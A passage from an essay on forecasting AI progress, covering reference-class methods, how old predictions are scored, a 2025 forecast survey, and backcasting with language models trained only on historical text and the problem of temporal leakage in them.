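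The list of goals would also need to be long. Suppose researchers had pursued each goal for 24 years without success, and the test covers the next 20. A first-trial probability of 1/100 predicts success for 14 per cent of the goals, and 1/300 predicts 5.8 per cent. With ten independent goals, the chance of no successes at all is 22 per cent in the first case and 55 per cent in the second, so even that result would be weak evidence for choosing between them. With a hundred independent goals, the expected numbers of successes are 14 and 6, which a test could usually tell apart. But milestones within AI are not independent, because one advance can achieve several at once. For instance, language models brought rapid progress in translation, summarising and answering questions with much the same method.

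### The dispute over the "outside view"

Davidson describes his method as an outside view, a term he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kokotajlo wants forecasters to stop using the phrase because people apply it to several different methods, and evidence that one of them works can lend undeserved authority to the rest. If forecasters say "reference class" instead, listeners will ask which class they used and why it is the best one. Davidson answers both questions clearly in his report, so readers who disagree know where to start.

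Yudkowsky expects the change of wording to achieve little. He predicts that people will choose whichever class gives the answer they want, call this reference class forecasting, and claim that research on good forecasters supports it. In his view, that research covers cases where the new example comes from the same source as the old ones. For instance, a person who bought Christmas presents late in previous years can use those years to predict this one. A skilled forecaster might also take a series that has followed a straight line for 20 years and extend it by five years, with the same error bars. He doesn't think the research covers picking five historical events that all ended the same way and declaring that a sixth belongs with them.

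His test is whether the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. If it does, the forecaster is making an analogy and should not claim the credibility of the outside view. Kokotajlo accepted this and agreed that much so-called reference class forecasting is only analogy, often a poor one.

Davidson's most informative class looks vulnerable to this criticism, since all 11 of its members succeeded. They also come from fields as different as medicine and transport, so AGI may differ from them no more than they differ from one another. AGI would then belong in the class by Yudkowsky's test, but only because the class is so broad. It could include nearly any ambitious project, so it gives little guidance about a particular one.

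Yudkowsky's own standard, extending 20 years of data by five, is hard to meet in AI. At that ratio, METR's seven-year series would support a forecast of less than two years. Forecasts about the 2030s have to rely on something weaker, whether a longer extrapolation from the same data, a theory of how AI works or a comparison with other technologies.

Defenders of reference classes reply that even the Christmas example requires judgement, because the forecaster must decide whether to use the last ten years, every year since becoming an adult, or a whole lifetime. On this view AGI is a much harder case of the same kind, and other ways of forecasting are just as open to motivated reasoning. Critics can at least replace an explicit class or change its weight and see how far the forecast moves, which they can't do with an expert's unexplained hunch. Davidson published a calculator for this purpose,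 and his estimates range from 1 to 18 per cent depending on the choices made. This openness is only a limited protection against motivated reasoning, because a forecaster can try many classes in private and publish only the convenient ones.

Backcasts can test some of these claims. Researchers have tested extrapolation from long series with thousands of hindcasts of technology costs, which let them measure its errors. A similar test is possible for reference classes with many members and clear dates. For example, an analyst could estimate the yearly chance that a mathematical conjecture is proved from those settled before 1950, then check the estimate against later decades. The same test would be nearly worthless for the 11 technologies, because the set includes only technologies that eventually succeeded.

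A backcast can also make it harder to choose a reference class just because it gives the answer the forecaster wants. If someone uses a class to argue that AGI is far off, others can ask them to apply the same class, with the same first-trial probability, to a list of older goals that somebody else compiled. If the class would have given almost no chance to most of the goals that researchers went on to reach, the forecaster has to explain why AGI is different. That explanation would have to rest on evidence about AGI itself, because a class can predict older goals well even if AGI doesn't belong to it.

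## Past forecasts, recorded and recreated

Davidson's formula leaves out what people in 1980 believed about AI. Forecasts from the time would show what well-informed people expected, uninfluenced by hindsight. Researchers can look for recorded forecasts or try to recreate them using a forecaster with no knowledge of later events. No living expert meets that condition, but a language model trained only on old text might.

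### Recorded predictions about AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made an early collection of 257 AI predictions for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The predictions were made since 1950, and 95 of them give a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. They found little difference between the dates experts and non-experts gave.

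In 1973, Donald Michie, who took part in the chess bet against Levy, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working on machine intelligence or something close to it. Their median estimate was that a computer with adult human intelligence would arrive in 50 years, or about 2022.

These scientists expected a much longer wait than many of the people in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. This may be partly because Michie put one question to a whole group, so people who expected a long wait answered it too. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has less reason to publish a date, so a collection of published predictions probably contains too many early ones.

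A date given without a probability is also hard to score. A respondent who answered "50 years" to Michie may have been nearly certain or guessing, and a wrong answer should be penalized more if the respondent was nearly certain.

### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few studies that had checked large sets of old forecasts, and he commissioned another to check at least 400. He still concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

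Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 expected automation to have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. This was correct if playing chess counts, since Deep Blue met that standard in 1997, but wrong if the machine also had to hold a conversation.

Even an exactly worded forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources for the actual number, but they differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

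Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they gave each one a 50 per cent chance, but very poorly calibrated if they gave each one 90 per cent.

It is also usually impossible to tell how hard an old forecast was, because few have a data series behind them. One exception is a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370, so a strict judge would mark the forecast wrong. But a straight line through the measurements from 1959 to 1972 gives only about 350, so the forecast was more accurate than simple extrapolation.

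Muehlhauser adds that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, with supporters citing forecasts that look prescient and skeptics citing famous failures. Writers probably make this worse by repeating striking predictions and forgetting dull ones. Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years is much better known than the sensible median forecast from the 1989 survey. A researcher can limit the problem by choosing a source first and then scoring every forecast in it.

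The psychologist Philip Tetlock designed his Expert Political Judgment project to produce a better record. It asked experts about events between 1 and 25 years ahead. Each question had a complete set of non-overlapping answers, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Every question therefore has a baseline, since random guessing among three answers is right a third of the time. Tetlock also planned from the beginning to check the results, which gave the experts a reason to try.

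Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. The forecasts looked up to 25 years ahead, so the longest came due only recently. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Both groups answered the same questions, so the study could measure how much expertise helped on each topic. A similar set of AI questions from 1988 would be very useful now.

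However, questions that are easy to score may not be the ones that matter most. Muehlhauser says Open Philanthropy's forecasts are often imprecise because the factors behind a grant decision are nearly impossible to state exactly. AI forecasters have this problem too. They can ask what score AI will get on a named benchmark, but they usually want to know how much of people's work AI will be able to do.

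### Forecasts for 2025

AI forecasts with exact questions now exist, but only over short lead times. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
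|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
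| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except the one for Cybench, but some respondents had better information than others. Several weeks after the survey opened, the organisers added results such as those of OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the best scores to 24 per cent on FrontierMath and 71.7 per cent on SWE-bench.

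Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the miss. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time, although three questions about one company are very little evidence. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category, even though the forecast covered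 only one year.

In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later, so the results did little to show whose long-range view was better. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, because one of them considers what the benchmarks measure less important.

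### When many misses share one cause

According to Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although their methods work well in other fields. One of its examples is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

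Some forecasting researchers don't think the misses between 2022 and 2026 show that anything is wrong. Events given a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty, and AI capabilities tend to rise together, so these researchers see the misses as one large error that shows up in many questions.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose forecasters face ten questions about AI milestones. They think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is on a fast course, where each milestone has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, and an 80 per cent chance of a slow course, where each has a 5 per cent chance. Their forecast for any one milestone is

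$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.22$$

If the questions were independent, the chance of all ten arriving would be about one in four million, and the forecasters would look hopeless if it happened. Given what the forecasters actually believed, the chance was 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7 per cent, so a reasonable forecaster could get a result this bad.

This defence works only for forecasts made at the same time. After seeing the first milestone arrive, the forecasters in the example should raise the chance of the fast course from 20 to 82 per cent, and their forecast for the next milestone from 22 to 75 per cent. Anyone who underestimated AI in 2023 could learn from that year's results before forecasting 2024. If forecasts keep missing in the same direction for several years, either each year brought a new surprise or the forecasters were too slow to change their minds.

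Some defenders also expect the errors to even out later. A shared cause gives no reason to expect that, because AI could stay on the fast course. The other explanation in Astral Codex Ten is that in AI, starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly does worse than trusting a general theory, such as the idea that more computation reliably produces better models.

The 2025 survey supports neither explanation very strongly. Forecasts were too low for revenue and Cybench but too high for SWE-bench and public concern, so a single belief about the speed of AI can't explain all the errors. Older forecasts also erred in the other direction. In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion far too early. Moving every date earlier to correct for the misses since 2022 would have made the 1958 forecasts worse.

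### Language models trained on old text

A language model trained only on documents from before 1931 should have no information about later events. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes such a model. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. The developers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

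They tested what talkie might have anticipated with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". For each one they calculated how surprising the text was to the model:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

Here $P(\text{text})$ is the probability that the model assigns to that exact sequence of words. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

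Surprise reflects the probability talkie assigns to a sentence's exact wording, not to the event it describes, so it doesn't measure how far ahead talkie can forecast. An 80-byte sentence with a surprise of 1 bit per byte has a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰, or less than one in a million billion billion. Even a sentence about an event the model read about many times can have a probability this small, because there are so many other ways to word it.

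Surprise scores also depend heavily on vocabulary. A sentence about a transistor or an astronaut contains words that were rare or unknown in 1930, while "The president died in office" contains only familiar ones. The sentence with unfamiliar words would probably score higher even if its event were easier to foresee. The plateau after the 1960s might mean that the model could no longer anticipate events, or only that the language had already become unfamiliar. All 5,000 events happened, so the test can't show whether talkie would give false events similar scores.

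A control model helps with some of this. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with an early cutoff, says researchers should compare any rise in surprise with the results of a model that has no such cutoff.

 For the pre-1913 model described below, the comparison was Llama 3.1, whose surprise stayed roughly flat across the centuries.

To get a real forecast from such a model, a researcher has to ask a question with a fixed set of answers. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.02 as the next word and "No" a probability of 0.06, the forecast is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.06), or 25 per cent. The researcher can score many such forecasts, including ones about events that never happened.

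Asking talkie for its opinion produces something more like the vague predictions of 1964. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model predicted no second world war, then added a warning that a spark might start one at any moment. Its description of 2026 had steamships linking London and New York in ten days. Liners were crossing the Atlantic in about five days by 1930, so this answer probably came from older books in its training text. A cutoff sets the latest date in a model's training text, but most of the text may be decades older.

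### How later knowledge gets in

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. Roosevelt took office in 1933, so the model's training data included text from after 1930. According to The Decoder, likely sources include later additions to old books, such as a preface from a 1960 edition of a 1925 book, and wrong dates in library catalogues. The developers used software to filter out such text, but material on the Second World War and the United Nations also got through.

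While training talkie to hold conversations, its developers also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, to judge talkie's answers. They acknowledge that this introduces some modern behaviour.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such leaks. They built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens from before 1913. Surprise scores were consistent with the cutoff, but the researchers say this isn't enough to rule out leakage, so they asked several historical models to explain events and give the year. Under the looser of two marking schemes, talkie's conversational version showed knowledge of 53 per cent of the events before its cutoff and 0.9 per cent (about nine of 1,025) of those after it.

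A model can have a low leakage rate just because it recalls very little. One small model in the comparison, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, leaked nothing under the looser scheme but recognised only 0.5 per cent of the events it should have known. Even for talkie, the count of nine events is probably too low, since it failed to recall almost half of the events that its text was supposed to cover.

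Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series. The library had dated each series by the year it began, so volumes from decades later passed the date filter. Such dating would be a serious problem for a backcast of AI, because much of the relevant evidence is in journals.

### How much look-ahead changes a score

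Financial researchers have the most experience with dated models, because they want to know whether an investment strategy would have worked at the time. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built two series of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a new version for each year from 1999 to 2024. They checked for leaks by prompting each version for the names of future presidents. None produced a future president's name before his first term, but four versions of ChronoGPT correctly gave Donald Trump for 2025. Those versions had cutoffs between 2017 and 2020, so their training data could not have included his second victory. The researchers attribute the answers to the models' tendency to repeat a recent name, but a simple test would have counted them as four successful forecasts.

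He and colleagues used the models to predict stock returns from news and found that they did about as well as the much larger Llama 3.1, whose training included later text. They concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in this task. Other results vary:

- *DatedGPT* (2026) compares twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Models whose training covered the outcomes earned an additional 0.26 percentage points per standard deviation in a test on stock returns, a statistically significant gain.
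- In *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026), a strategy based on the 1999 version of ChronoGPT had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.38, compared with 3.62 for Llama 2. The difference can't all be look-ahead, because Llama 2 is also a larger and more capable model.
- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, found the opposite effect in models trained on numbers instead of text. Versions that had seen later US returns forecast worse than properly dated ones in 18 of 20 comparisons.

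Chen and colleagues suggest that patterns learned from a later period may not suit an earlier one. They add that a forecast that breaks the date rule remains invalid even if it scores badly. For AI, this means nobody can correct a contaminated backcast by subtracting a standard amount from its score.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, worked out where leakage should do the most damage. Suppose a model would honestly give an event a probability of 10 per cent, and the event happens. The honest Brier score is 0.81. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 55 per cent, the score falls to about 0.20. The model has gained three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer outright. In general, if $b$ is the honest score and $w$ is the fraction of the distance that the forecast moves, the improvement is

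$$b\,w(2-w)$$

The improvement is therefore largest for surprising events, where $b$ is high. This was tested by training two copies of a model on 95 million tokens that included invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The training data was the same for both, except that only one copy's reports stated the outcomes. A single report improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 reports by 0.063. With 64 reports, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

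This is a problem for AI backcasts because the events that surprised people, such as ChatGPT's success, are the ones a backcast most needs to test and the ones later writers mention most often.

Zhang and Stadie show that the usual check for leakage, comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after the models' cutoffs, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model has more recent information about events soon after its cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage. They recommend looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff or comparing the model with a similar one whose training data can't include the outcomes. With these methods they detected one jump in a recent commercial model, GPT-5.5, at its cutoff of December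 2025.

Even with a dated model, what a forecaster can look up remains a separate problem. *Hindcast* addresses it with a dated archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, and all nine models were older than the events they had to forecast. But the median forecast was for only 23 days ahead, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts over years.

The researchers also used the outcomes to choose questions. They kept only markets for which earlier posts strongly supported the result that later occurred, then balanced the numbers of "yes" and "no" results. In the original pool, 83 per cent had resolved "no". A forecaster who gave every market a 17 per cent chance of "yes" would have a Brier score of about 0.14 on that pool but about 0.36 on the balanced set. The selection suits the paper's purpose of testing how well models use evidence when it exists, but the scores do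 not measure how predictable the world is.

### A test on AI progress

A recreated forecast of AI would need a model with a suitable cutoff, such as 1990 or 2010. The table shows some existing model families, taken mainly from a survey in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models with early cutoffs.

| Models | Cutoffs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| StoriesLM | 1900–1963 | 110 million |
| Ranke-4B | 1913–1946 | 4 billion |
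| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion |
| ChronoGPT | Every year, 1999–2024 | 1.55 billion |
| DatedGPT | Every year, 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion |

A forecaster could use the 2010 version of ChronoGPT today, but no model in the table has a cutoff near 1990. Text from that period is hard to collect because most of it is still in copyright and too little of it was on the web. He et al. assembled only 7 billion tokens of suitable text from before 2000 and had to train on it about ten times. Adding talkie's much larger collection would improve a model's English but provide no information about computers.

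Small models trained on little text may also be too weak to forecast well. On a test of common sense, ChronoGPT's 1999 version scored 37 per cent, while GPT-2 XL, a model of similar size from 2019, scored 48 per cent. If such a model forecast AI badly, the cause could be its poor reasoning or a lack of evidence in 1999. Also asking it to forecast elections, prices and other technologies would help to show which. If it did well on those questions and badly on AI, that would support the claim that AI is unusually hard to forecast.

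Levine and colleagues expect capability to improve. They planned to train a model at about the level of GPT-3 by the summer of 2026, and they estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to match the original ChatGPT. But that text dates from long before AI research began.

The questions should come from lists that people wrote before the outcomes were known. Grace's 2013 report is one candidate, because she chose its six areas of computing without knowing how deep learning would affect them. A researcher could ask the 2013 version of DatedGPT how far each measure in the report would rise by 2018 and 2023, and compare its answers with straight-line extrapolation. For 1990, the survey at the 1989 computer chess championship would supply a question that 43 people answered, so a researcher could compare the recreated forecast with real ones.

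Leakage checks would need to cover AI in particular. In a small test, Songrun He and colleagues gave each ChronoBERT model a sentence about the release of ChatGPT in 2022 with the first part of the name missing, and no model with a cutoff before then filled it in correctly. A fuller check would include less famous events, such as benchmark results and research papers, and would trace any correct answers to their source. Researchers would also have to avoid using a modern model to train the old one to answer questions.

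Even a clean test might have too few outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which tests economic forecasts for later knowledge, reports that its comparison of forecast accuracy lacked the statistical power to detect an advantage from look-ahead. AI questions from a single cutoff would also be far from independent. Using several cutoffs would help if the forecast periods didn't overlap much, but only seven separate five-year periods fit between 1990 and 2025.

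The researchers could not have removed all hindsight. Chen and colleagues point out that their dated models use designs that did not exist on the forecast dates, and the same is true of every model in the table. A good forecast from a 1990 model would show that text from the time contained useful evidence about AI, but nobody in 1990 had a machine that could extract it.

Several groups are interested in experiments of this kind. Levine and colleagues intend to measure how forecasts improve with model size and worsen with lead time, and Luo and colleagues list retrospective forecasting as a direction for future work. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI with no knowledge of modern events as the ideal set-up for testing long-range forecasts. It also reports that an easier alternative, telling a current model to assume that AI will progress quickly, fails because the model raises its estimates for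 every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply for each one.
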